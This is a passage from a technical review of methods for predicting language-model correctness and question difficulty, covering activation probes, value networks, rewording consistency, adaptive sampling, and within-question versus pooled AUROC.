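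A classifier can use a question's topic to predict whether an answer is correct. If a model gets most algebra questions right and most geometry questions wrong, the word "triangle" will predict failure. Including equal numbers of right and wrong attempts at each question prevents this, because "triangle" then appears about equally often in right and wrong attempts. This balancing excludes every question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, so the results describe only the questions in between. The training and test sets must still contain different questions, but that separation alone doesn't stop the classifier from using topic, since new geometry questions also contain "triangle".

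An answer stated in the text creates a different shortcut. If C is the right option more often than the others, a classifier can learn to label traces that end in C as correct. Balancing how often each option is correct removes this shortcut. Ivanova and colleagues made the professor's hint always correct and compared only traces that ended in the right answer, so the answer no longer showed which traces had followed the hint. Most of their rare-answer questions are moral dilemmas for a similar reason. They also asked GPT-5.2 each dilemma 50 times to make sure it couldn't find the common answer just by giving its own.

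Balancing removes only the shortcuts that someone has thought of. In the task about agreeing with a user, the model was often unsure before the user gave an opinion, and forced-answer entropy alone separated the two kinds of trace with an AUROC of 0.83 on unfamiliar data. A method could therefore score well on this task by detecting uncertainty rather than the user's influence. Training a classifier on the suspected feature alone, as Ivanova and colleagues did, shows how much of a result that feature could explain.

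Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the classifier's purpose. A system that only has to guess when a trace will end can reasonably use the trace's length, and balanced test data would understate its performance. Balancing also changes how often each label occurs, so a classifier trained on equal numbers of right and wrong attempts needs recalibrating before its scores can be used as probabilities.

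## Estimating the difficulty of a question

Most of the scores described so far require at least part of an answer. A system that sets how much computation to use on a question would ideally have an estimate of the question's difficulty before the model writes anything. At that point all attempts at the question are identical, so the estimate can only concern the question itself. It may be an estimate of either one model's pass rate or population difficulty, which is the share of a reference group that gets the question wrong.

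### Before any reasoning

#### Trivia and mathematics

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question, let the model answer, and marked the answer. If μ₁ is the average activation vector for questions the model got right and μ₀ the average for those it got wrong, the direction is w = μ₁ − μ₀. A new question with activations h scores

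(h − μ)·w / |w|,

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. Suppose the activations have only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. The direction is then (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A question at (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, because it lies half a unit from the midpoint on the "right" side. The second number has no effect, since the two averages don't differ on it.

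The team used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each one, they found the direction on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it unchanged to other questions. They compared it with a logistic regression on the question's text, which a separate OpenAI model had converted into 3,072 numbers, and with a confidence from 0 to 100 that the model stated itself. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the six models:

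| Questions | Direction in the activations | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA itself, the text classifier did better than the activations for five of the six models. The direction found in the activations had the advantage of still working on other factual questions. It was close to chance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and adding more trivia questions didn't help.

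A direction found on GSM8K questions worked reasonably well on that dataset, so the activations do contain some information about success on word problems, but in a different direction. The models got only 10.7% to 44.3% of the GSM8K questions right. Models of this size usually do much better when they write out their working, so the result may mostly apply to answers given without it.

The trivia direction may partly track how well known the subject is. Among one model's right answers, the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. Questions that models answered with "I don't know" scored even lower than other questions they got wrong. Familiarity with a subject helps a model recall facts, but it is a poor predictor of whether the model will set up a word problem correctly.

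#### Larger reasoning budgets

Lugoloobi and colleagues got better results with linear probes trained on mathematics questions. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, the probe predicted whether the model's single most likely answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for TF-IDF on the question and 0.61 for the question's length. For a general-purpose model of the same size, the probe did worse than question length, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.73.

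They then changed the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B. The AUROCs below are for predicting whether a majority vote over five attempts is right, averaged over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025. The correlations are with the model's pass rate on E2H-AMC, a set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions:

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy of the vote | AUROC, probe | AUROC, TF-IDF | Correlation, probe | Correlation, TF-IDF |
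|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes the model's success harder to read from its activations. But predictions from TF-IDF, which doesn't use the activations, worsened almost as much as the probe's. A simpler explanation is that success itself becomes harder to predict from the question. With more reasoning, the model solves many of the questions that look difficult, and the remaining failures may depend more on what happens during the attempt.

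The measurements also make the decline less certain. At high effort, the model missed only two of the 30 AIME questions (93.3% accuracy), and a third of the average AUROC depends on those two failures. The correlations use nearly 3,000 test questions, but they compare the probe with pass rates from only five attempts per question. When most of those pass rates are 1, there are few differences between questions for even a good predictor to rank.

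At high effort, replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.76 but lowered the correlation with pass rate from 0.40 to 0.11. It is therefore unclear whether the activations contain a signal that the linear probe misses.

#### A value for every point in the response

In *The LLM Already Knows*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate, at every token, how good the finished answer will be. They then applied the network to the question alone.

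They treat the model's writing as a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. A language model draws on all the earlier text as well as the latest token, so they define the state sₜ as the latest token together with all the hidden states so far. This state contains everything the model uses to continue. The initial state, s₀, comes from the question.

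The value V(s) of a state is the average mark the model would get if it continued from there many times. Suppose a model starts one way in 70% of attempts and another way in 30%, and that 90% of the first group and 20% of the second end in the right answer. The value of the question is then

V(s₀) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

This is the model's pass rate if a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The general formula multiplies the value by a discount factor, γ, at every step. If γ is below 1, long answers lower the value even when they are as likely to be right as short ones. For example, with γ = 0.999, a right answer after 1,000 tokens counts as 0.37.

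Training compares the estimates at neighbouring tokens. If the network gives 0.60 at one token and 0.80 at the next, and γ is 1, training moves the first estimate towards the second. At the last token, it moves the estimate towards the actual mark. Information about the result therefore passes back along the response to the question. In practice, the network's input is only the last layer's activations at the current token, a much smaller state than the theory assumes.

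The method needs no labels when it is used, but training it requires a score for every response. The score is based on the gold answer when a question has a definite answer, and comes from a separate reward model when the question is open-ended. Zhu and colleagues count a question as easy if all three test attempts are right and hard otherwise. Under this strict standard, a question with a pass rate of 0.8 has a 51% chance (0.8³) of counting as easy.

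The AUROCs below show how well three methods separated easy questions from hard ones for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that accepts images:

| Questions | Value network | Agreement among ten attempts | Asking "Is this question difficult for you?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (questions about images) | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| MathVista | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
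| CommonsenseQA | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| StrategyQA | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| GSM8K | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The value network did best on every set, although on GSM8K it was only slightly ahead of agreement. The comparison did not include a classifier trained on the question's text. MMBench and ScienceQA mix many kinds of question, so the network might do well by recognising the kinds the model usually gets wrong.

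A network trained on ScienceQA still reached an AUROC of 0.89 on MMBench. It did no better than chance on another language model, with AUROCs of 0.47 and 0.50, so each language model needs its own network.

### Setting the number of attempts

Majority voting over many attempts, often called self-consistency, wastes computation on questions that the model would answer correctly the first time. Yoon, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier*, use a probe to decide which questions need more than one attempt:

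1. Train a linear probe on problems from MATH, which have difficulty levels from 1 to 5. The probe learns to separate level 1 from level 5 and never sees the levels between.
2. Apply it to the activations at the last token of a new question, which gives a probability that the question is hard.
3. Compare this probability with the average for the whole dataset. If it is lower, make one attempt and keep the answer.
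4. Otherwise, sample in groups of up to five until one answer has more than half of the votes, or the total reaches 40.

The probe is trained to predict the difficulty levels supplied with the problems, so it needs no gold answers. For the same reason, it doesn't learn which problems this particular model gets wrong.

These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The older adaptive method in the table estimates difficulty through extra model calls before it starts answering:

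| Benchmark | Attempts per question, older method | Attempts per question, probe | Accuracy, 40 attempts | Accuracy, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17.5 | 6.7 | 66.7% | 69.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 34.1 | 24.7 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 33.9 | 26.2 | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 23.1 | 8.7 | 36.7% | 38.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 11.1 | 6.6 | 56.6% | 56.4% |

The drop in accuracy on AIME 2025 equals one question out of 30. Accuracy on the other benchmarks was about the same or higher, and the method used fewer tokens on every benchmark.

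The probe's share of this saving is unclear because the two methods also use different stopping rules. The older method samples until 95% of the answers agree, while the new one can stop after three matching answers out of five. A fair test would use the same rule for both.

The threshold in step 3 is also relative, because it is the average for the dataset. Some questions therefore fall below it even on AIME, where single answers are nearly always wrong. Those questions get one attempt because they look easier than the other AIME questions, not because the model is likely to solve them. Someone who receives questions one at a time would have to estimate the average in advance.

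Lugoloobi and colleagues use their probes to choose between models instead. Each model i in the pool has its own probe, which estimates the chance pᵢ that it will answer correctly, and a cost cᵢ between 0 and 1. The system chooses the model with the highest

pᵢ − λcᵢ,

where λ sets how much cost matters. With λ = 0.2, a cheap model with a cost of 0.1 and an 80% chance scores 0.78, and beats a model with a cost of 1 and a 90% chance, which scores 0.70. If the cheap model's chance is only 30%, it scores 0.28 and the expensive one wins.

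On MATH, the system matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost. On AIME 2025, the saving was 37%. On GSM8K, the system identified a cheap mathematics model that was as accurate as GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, for about a seventh of the cost. A user could learn this without a probe by testing each model once on GSM8K.

A wrong estimate does more harm when the choice is whether to reason at all. Tan and colleagues tried two forced-answer rules for making this choice, but one lost many right answers and the other hardly ever skipped reasoning.

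### Population difficulty from one model's answers

A question that is hard for one model may be easy for others, so one model's pass rate isn't enough to sort a new benchmark by difficulty. Measuring population difficulty directly means running every model in the group. Bao and colleagues tested whether signals from a single model could replace those runs.

The team used 500 problems from E2H-AMC and 500 from HARP, both sets of competition mathematics problems. The eight reference models have 8 to 70 billion parameters. Seven come from six model families, and the eighth is a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on Llama. When the team studies one model's signals, it again counts failures only among the other seven.

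#### Rewording the question

One signal measures whether the model's answer survives a change of wording. A language model rewrites the question in seven ways that should leave the answer unchanged, and the model under study answers each version. Seven answers form 21 pairs, and the score is

rewording inconsistency = 1 − (pairs with the same answer)/21.

The complex-number problem from the opening section asks for the value of z + 6/z, given an equation that z satisfies. The right option is E, −2. Qwen3-8B answered the original correctly, but its answers to the reworded versions varied:

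| Change to the question | Answer |
|---|---|
| New wording | E |
| Conditions in a different order | A |
| Equivalent notation | E |
| Outline with headings | A |
| Dialogue between two people | None found |
| Options in a table | A |
| Chinese translation | None found |

The two Es form one matching pair and the three As form three. So 4 of the 21 pairs match, and the inconsistency is 17/21, or 0.81. Six of the eight reference models failed this problem, so the high score fits the problem's population difficulty.

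A missing answer never counts as a match, even with another missing answer. If the calculation left out the two missing answers, 4 of 10 pairs would agree and the inconsistency would be 0.60. The score therefore combines disagreement between answers with failures to produce a readable answer, and those failures may reflect the format more than the mathematics.

#### Comparing the signals

Bao and colleagues also computed semantic entropy from seven ordinary attempts at the unchanged question, the number of tokens in the solution, and the average entropy of the next-token probabilities. The table gives the Spearman correlation of each signal with population difficulty, first for all questions and then for only those the model got right:

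| Signal | HARP, all | HARP, right only | E2H-AMC, all | E2H-AMC, right only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording inconsistency | 0.532 | 0.423 | 0.557 | 0.550 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.509 | 0.398 | 0.508 | 0.476 |
| Solution length | 0.573 | 0.481 | 0.489 | 0.588 |
| Token entropy | 0.236 | 0.150 | 0.262 | 0.133 |

The first two rows are averages over four models and the last two are averages over eight, so small differences between them mean little. Token entropy is clearly the weakest, with a correlation of 0.027 for one model on HARP.

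Solution length does about as well as the two agreement signals, even though it needs only one answer instead of seven. Averaging the length over the seven reworded versions raised its correlation on HARP to 0.623, the highest of any signal there. Length is useful for ranking questions answered by one model, but if one model writes more than another, the questions aren't necessarily harder for it.

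On HARP, the length of one model's solutions correlated more strongly with the failures of the seven other models than four models' failures did with those of the other four. Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways, and the median correlation between the two groups' difficulty rankings was only 0.463. The correlation was low partly because the share of four models that fail a question can take only five values, which produces many ties. On E2H-AMC, the median was 0.818, and every signal from a single model had a much lower correlation.

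#### Questions the model got right

The signals correlate with difficulty even among questions the model answered correctly, so they do more than detect its mistakes. The correlations were much weaker on questions the model got wrong, between 0.14 and 0.21 across both datasets. Questions that one model misses are often hard for the others too, so there may be less variation in difficulty to detect.

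But restricting the analysis to right answers doesn't hold the model's pass rate constant, because each question is counted as right or wrong by a single answer. Qwen3-8B got the complex-number problem right in its original form but in only two of seven reworded versions, so its pass rate on that problem may well be low. On the square-root exercise that only one of the eight models missed, Qwen3-8B got the original wrong and all seven reworded versions right. Rewording inconsistency may therefore predict population difficulty largely because it reflects Qwen3-8B's own pass rate, which tends to be low on questions other models also fail.

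#### Other subjects

Bao and colleagues repeated the test on reading comprehension, logical deduction, and exam questions in six MMLU subjects. Rewording inconsistency correlated positively with population difficulty in all nine combinations of model and task, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.48. Solution length also correlated positively in all nine, while token entropy correlated positively in some and negatively in others.

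These results are less precise than those for mathematics because they come from only three models. Excluding the model under study leaves two, so difficulty can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

#### Where a stronger model helps

The hardest questions are not always the best ones to send to a stronger model. Bao and colleagues grouped 200 questions from E2H-AMC and 200 from MMLU by difficulty and compared GPT-5.4 with the average of two smaller models:

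| Difficulty | E2H-AMC, smaller models | E2H-AMC, GPT-5.4 | MMLU, smaller models | MMLU, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0% | 33% | 0% | 47% |
| Hard | 23% | 69% | 10% | 87% |
| Easy | 61% | 92% | 52% | 92% |
| Easiest | 100% | 94% | 100% | 98% |

The gain is largest in the "hard" group, because GPT-5.4 also fails many of the hardest questions. The smaller models' scores of exactly 0% and 100% suggest that their own results helped define the groups. GPT-5.4 probably shows small losses on the easiest questions because these were chosen so that the smaller models had a perfect score, which it could only match or fall below.

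Following this pattern, the team sent a question to a stronger model only when the question's rewording consistency was neither very high nor very low. They chose the limits for each dataset using 30 questions with gold answers and tested the rule on 280 others. For Qwen3-8B, the rule beat sending questions at random by about 0.3 percentage points, which is less than one question. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, it beat the best alternative by 0.7 points when the target was to send 10% of questions, and by 4.4 points when the target was 20%. Writing and answering seven reworded versions also takes compute, and for short questions it could take more than asking the stronger model straight away.

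### Human difficulty and model difficulty

Human-based difficulty ratings only partly match how hard questions are for models. Bao and colleagues compared the ratings that come with each dataset with the share of their eight models that failed each question. The Spearman correlation was 0.354 on HARP and 0.535 on E2H-AMC.

If both kinds of difficulty follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.354 means that, for two questions picked at random, the one that is harder for people is also harder for models about 62% of the time. A correlation of 0.535 raises this to about 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Human ratings are therefore good enough to ensure that a large test contains a range of difficulty, but too unreliable to decide how much computation a model needs for one question. Model failures are just as poor a guide to which questions students will find hard.

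The low figure for HARP probably exaggerates the difference between people and models, since two groups of models don't agree well there either. On E2H-AMC, groups of models agree closely with each other and much less closely with people, so the same explanation doesn't apply.

Activations predict human difficulty much better than they predict the model's own success. On E2H-AMC, the predictions of Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes correlated at 0.83 to 0.87 with a difficulty score based on students' results, but at only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's pass rate. Much of the information about human difficulty is in the wording, since predictions from TF-IDF alone reached a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74. Harder competition problems may use the vocabulary of more advanced topics.

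The method of Yoon and colleagues trains a probe on the difficulty levels in MATH. These levels are easy to learn, and the probe's scores rise steadily from level 1 to level 5, but the method needs to predict whether the model's first answer is likely to be wrong. In the experiments of Lugoloobi and colleagues, a probe trained on the model's own results predicted its success better than human difficulty ratings did at every effort setting. The correlation between that probe's predictions and the human ratings also fell from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort, so the ratings became a worse substitute as the model solved more of the problems that students find hard.

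GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer reasoning traces on problems that students found hard and on problems it was less likely to solve. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects human difficulty rather than the model's own uncertainty. That conclusion doesn't fit well with the longer traces on problems the model was less likely to solve, or with Bao and colleagues' finding that solution length is one of the better signals of difficulty for models.

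#### Asking the model

The method that takes the least compute is to ask the model to rate the question's difficulty, since the reply is a single digit. Bao and colleagues asked models to rate how hard each problem would be for a strong AI model, from 1 (trivial) to 5 (olympiad level), without solving it. The ratings correlated with population difficulty at 0.466 on HARP and 0.390 on E2H-AMC. These correlations are weaker than those for solution length or rewording inconsistency but stronger than those for token entropy.

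Asking models how likely they were to answer correctly worked less well, with correlations of 0.386 and 0.293. When Zhu and colleagues asked for a yes or no on whether a question was difficult, the AUROC for predicting the model's own success ranged from 0.38 to 0.60 across two models and six datasets. The models tended to call most questions easy, and a yes-or-no reply can't rank questions that get the same answer. A rating from 1 to 5 can rank questions usefully even if the model is overconfident about all of them.

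## Separating a hard question from a failed attempt

Once a model has begun reasoning, its attempts at the same question differ. A probe's score could then separate attempts that will succeed from those that will fail, or it could still reflect only the question's difficulty. Both kinds of probe can reach the same pooled AUROC, so telling them apart requires examining the pairs of attempts that AUROC compares.

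### Splitting pooled AUROC

Suppose a model makes several attempts at each question, of which cᵢ are right and wᵢ are wrong on question i. Pooled AUROC compares every right attempt with every wrong one, which makes (Σcᵢ)(Σwᵢ) pairs. Only Σcᵢwᵢ of them come from the same question, so their share is

λ = Σcᵢwᵢ / ((Σcᵢ)(Σwᵢ)).

AUROC is an average over pairs, and an average over two groups is the weighted average of the group averages:

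pooled AUROC = λ × (within-question AUROC) + (1 − λ) × (between-question AUROC).

For the two-question example in the opening section, λ is 0.18 and the formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.9.

In a larger benchmark, only 1% of the pairs might come from the same question. If a probe has a within-question AUROC of 0.55, which is close to chance, and a between-question AUROC of 0.82, its pooled AUROC is 0.01 × 0.55 + 0.99 × 0.82 = 0.817. If the probe ranked attempts at the same question perfectly and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise only to 0.822.

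A share of 1% is not unusually low. If a model makes the same number of attempts at each of N questions, λ is at most 1/N, and it is lower when some questions are much harder than others. Making more attempts at each question doesn't raise λ, because the number of pairs from different questions grows as fast as the number from the same question.

Pooling can also rank two scores in the wrong order. With λ still at 1%, a score with 0.70 within questions and 0.75 between them has a pooled figure of 0.750, while one with 0.52 and 0.83 has 0.827. The second score looks better, even though it is almost useless for choosing between attempts. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling four sets of questions that differ in difficulty can cause such reversals, and relates them to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined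 data disappears or reverses within each group.

The between-question part of the pooled AUROC can reflect mistake detection as well as question difficulty. A score that detected every mistake would have an AUROC of 1 both within and between questions, because it would also rank right attempts above wrong attempts at other questions. A high pooled AUROC could therefore come from a probe that uses information from the attempt, the question, or both.

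#### One attempt per question

Many studies generate a single answer to each question, often by choosing the most likely token at each step. Each question then has either one right attempt or one wrong attempt, so cᵢwᵢ is zero for every question and λ is zero. Within-question AUROC is undefined, not 0.5, because there are no pairs to compute it from.

Bulut (2026) concludes in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that when a probe on reasoning traces is tested with one attempt per question, a pooled AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks different questions. Differences in difficulty alone can therefore produce any AUROC value. The studies by Afzal and colleagues and by Grünefeld and colleagues, described earlier, both used one attempt per question.

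### Predicting success after four tokens

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) examines how early in a trace a probe can predict whether the answer will be right. David took 1,500 MATH problems, half from the two easiest levels and half from the two hardest, and had Qwen3-8B write one solution to each, with a limit of 512 tokens. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones.

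The probe was a logistic regression on the final layer's activations, averaged over the last four tokens of a prefix. After four tokens of reasoning, it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.84, and the score stayed around 0.8 past the first hundred tokens. Next-token entropy and prefix length together reached at most 0.59. David concludes that the model internally estimates its chance of being correct within a few tokens.

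The probe's AUROC after four tokens may reflect the mix of easy and hard problems, since four tokens is hardly enough to begin a solution. A score based only on whether a problem came from the easy or the hard half would be high for 72.6% of the right answers and 18.0% of the wrong ones, for an AUROC of (1 + 0.726 − 0.180)/2, or about 0.77. Within the two halves, the probe's AUROC after four tokens was 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones, but each half still contains two levels and many topics. David's baselines can't rule this explanation out because they use the entropy and length of the prefix, not the question. A within-question test isn't possible because there is only one trace per problem.

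The probe did worse on longer prefixes. David attributes this to sample selection, because a trace drops out once it ends and traces on easy problems tend to end first. Only 566 of the 1,500 traces lasted 512 tokens, and these were mostly failed attempts at hard problems, which left less variation for the probe to use. In support, he reports that accuracy hardly changed with prefix length within each half. These 566 traces had also reached the length limit, so some of the failures may be solutions the model never finished.

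### A score that never reads the trace

To test how well difficulty alone predicts whether an attempt is right, Bulut scored each attempt by the share of the other attempts at the same problem that were right. The score uses neither the attempt's trace nor the text of the problem. On 192,315 public attempts by DeepSeek-R1 at 91,573 mathematics problems, its AUROC was 0.873. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score was 1 if that attempt was right and 0 if it was wrong.

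The same method reached 0.917 on 64 graduate-level science questions that Llama-3.3-70B had attempted 256 times each. Bulut gives a range of 0.79 to 0.95 for published results from probes on reasoning, so the method scores within that range even though it ignores the attempt.

This score requires a gold answer to each question it scores, so it is impractical as a method. It only shows how much of a pooled AUROC could be due to difficulty.

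Leaving out an attempt's own result makes every wrong attempt score higher than every right one on the same question. If nine of ten attempts are right, each right attempt scores 8/9, because one of the other nine failed, and the wrong attempt scores 9/9. Within-question AUROC is therefore 0. This result comes from the arithmetic and carries no information about the attempts, so the right reference for "no signal" is still 0.5.

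### The same probe within questions

The yardstick shows that a probe could get a high AUROC from difficulty, but it doesn't show that any published probe does. Bulut therefore rebuilt David's probe using 128 MATH problems, each with 256 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. He ran the saved tokens through a compressed copy of that model to recover the activations, then used the same kind of probe on the last four tokens of each prefix.

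The pooled test used eight attempts at every problem. The within-question test used all 256 attempts at each of the 22 problems where the model had both succeeded and failed often enough. These problems account for 94% of all failures in the data.

| Reasoning tokens read | Pooled AUROC | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
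| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

At four tokens, the pooled result is almost the same as David's, and the within-question result is at chance level. The 95% interval for the within-question result is 0.466 to 0.527, so a large average effect is very unlikely. Ranking attempts by their problem's pass rate on the other 255 attempts would give a pooled AUROC of 0.981 on the same data, so the probe's estimate of difficulty is also fairly poor.

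David's account of the later decline does not easily explain the fall in the pooled column. Most of that fall had happened by 16 tokens, and no easy problems had dropped out by then, since all of Bulut's traces were still running at 128 tokens. Bulut's explanation is that activations just after the prompt still contain a good deal of information about the problem, and that those at later tokens contain less.

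But the two studies agree only at the start. David's probe was still near 0.8 when Bulut's had fallen to near 0.55. The studies used different models, and David trained on many more problems and left out the middle difficulty level, which makes difficulty easier to learn. The decline in David's data may well come from sample selection, and the decline in Bulut's may well come from fading information.

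#### Three problems with a real signal

A probe trained on pooled data might learn difficulty and miss a weaker signal about the attempt. After reporting the planned results, Bulut looked for that weaker signal in two ways.

He subtracted each problem's average activations from those of each attempt at it, which removes what the attempts have in common, then trained a new probe on the differences. On problems outside the training data, the probe's within-question AUROC was 0.490 at four tokens, rose to 0.556 at 32 tokens, and was between 0.52 and 0.54 after that.

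Bulut also trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. Most found nothing, but three had AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78 at four tokens. With 22 probes, a few high scores will occur by luck, and when he shuffled the labels, the best of the 22 scored as high as 0.76. The two highest results are clearly above that, while the third is marginal.

In the two problems with the strongest signal, the failed attempts were between a sixth and a quarter as long as the successful ones. The model had occasionally answered with little reasoning, and one could detect this from the first tokens. In the third problem, right and wrong attempts were about equally long, so the difference must lie in how they begin.

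The model usually solves all three of these problems, failing 17 to 49 of 256 attempts at each. Together they account for 84 of the 2,178 failures, so they make up only about 4% of Bulut's main average, which weights problems by their number of failures. On the problems that the model usually fails, he found no early sign of which attempts would succeed.

#### The pre-registered test

Bulut also ran an experiment whose rules he fixed before seeing the results. Two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, attempted 89 MATH problems, 17 of which he set aside for a single final test. One classifier used only facts available before the reasoning started: the problem's difficulty level and topic, five simple counts from its text, and which model was answering. A second classifier used the same facts plus fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens of reasoning, such as average entropy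 and how much the activations changed from token to token.

The AUROC for predicting a right answer was 0.83 without the measurements and 0.85 with them. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.054 to +0.167, so the result is consistent with both no effect and a very useful one. The test had only 33 traces, so a much narrower interval was unlikely. Facts about the question already predicted all of Gemma's results correctly, so the measurements could not improve the predictions for that model.

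This test fails to find a signal in the early reasoning, which is much weaker than showing that there isn't one. The within-question result for the rebuilt probe is better evidence, because it comes from 5,632 attempts and has a narrow interval.

### Training on attempts at the same question

*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same drop with other models and describes an attempt to train a probe that avoids it. The study used four open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and three benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-500, and a logic task about the order of three objects. Each model attempted every question 32 times, and no question was used for both training and testing.

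They first trained an ordinary linear probe on activations 15% of the way through the trace. These are its AUROCs, averaged over the four models:

| Benchmark | Across questions | Within questions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Logic task | 0.72 | 0.52 |

The within-question figure was lower in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, by at least 0.13 in eleven of them. The exception was a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose figure on GSM8K fell only from 0.63 to 0.62.

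Forced answers give another reason to doubt that early probes detect progress. For two of the models on GSM8K, He and colleagues cut the traces at several points and sampled 128 forced answers at each. Near the start, a probe predicted the final result well even though almost none of the forced answers were right, so it was probably using something other than progress. Its AUROC then fell before rising again towards the end, which is consistent with a signal about difficulty fading and a signal about the attempt appearing later.

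#### How the paired training works

Their method, PAIR, trains on pairs made up of a right and a wrong attempt at the same question. The probe gives each attempt a score s, and the loss for a pair is

−ln σ(s₊ − s₋),

where s₊ is the score of the right attempt and s₋ that of the wrong one. If the scores are 2.0 and 1.2, the difference is 0.8 and the loss is 0.37. If the question is easy and this adds 3 to both scores, the difference is still 0.8, so the probe gains nothing by detecting that the question is easy.

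The method also has to decide which parts of two traces to compare, since the second step may be setup in one trace and the main calculation in another. He et al. map the steps of each trace onto a fixed number of phases by relative position, and each phase has its own probe. With five phases, the steps of a three-step trace go to phases 1, 3 and 5.

Within-question AUROC generally rose from the early phases to the late ones, whether they used three, four, five or six phases. The table gives the results for the last phase, followed by those of an ordinary probe that reads the tokens just before the answer:

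| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Logic task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.77 / 0.83 | 0.74 / 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.91 / 0.48 | 0.89 / 0.79 | 0.86 / 0.84 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.74 / 0.60 | 0.75 / 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (8B) | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.94 / 0.92 |

Activations late in the trace therefore contain a substantial signal about the individual attempt. It is less clear how much paired training helps to detect it. The ordinary probe is often nearly as good, and on MATH-500 it is better for Llama and equal for the distilled model, so using activations from late in the trace may matter more than training on pairs. The paired probe also had more training data, with up to 128 pairs per question, while the ordinary probe was trained on a single attempt per question.

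He and colleagues then used PAIR to choose the best of the 32 attempts. For Llama, the chosen attempt was correct 87.3% of the time on GSM8K and 46.6% on MATH-500. They compared these results only with choices made using other probes. The practical value of the score is hard to judge without a comparison to the natural baseline, a majority vote over the same 32 attempts.

Adding the learned directions to Llama's activations while it was writing raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 79.3% to 84.6%. Nearly all of the gain came from changes in the first two phases, where the probes separate right and wrong attempts least well. An early change has more of the trace left to influence. The result suggests that the directions do more than reflect an answer already written down, although a comparison with random directions of the same size would strengthen the evidence.

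### An early signal in one small model

Some evidence points the other way. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) probed a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for every token. The probe read the first 48 tokens of attempts at artificial logic puzzles, using only attempts in which the model had not yet given an answer. It predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence.

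On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, token confidence combined with simple facts about the puzzle did about as well as the probe, so difficulty could account for much of the pooled result. But when Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. If the pairs are independent, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the result is well above the 50% expected by chance.

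A language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so part of this signal was in the written text. The signal was strongest where the wrong attempt was about to commit to an answer first. For a short puzzle, 48 tokens can be a good part of the solution, so this result and Bulut's may differ mainly in how much of the work the model had done by the cutoff. Kirin's within-question tests on GSM8K and on a related model were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

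### How far the results reach

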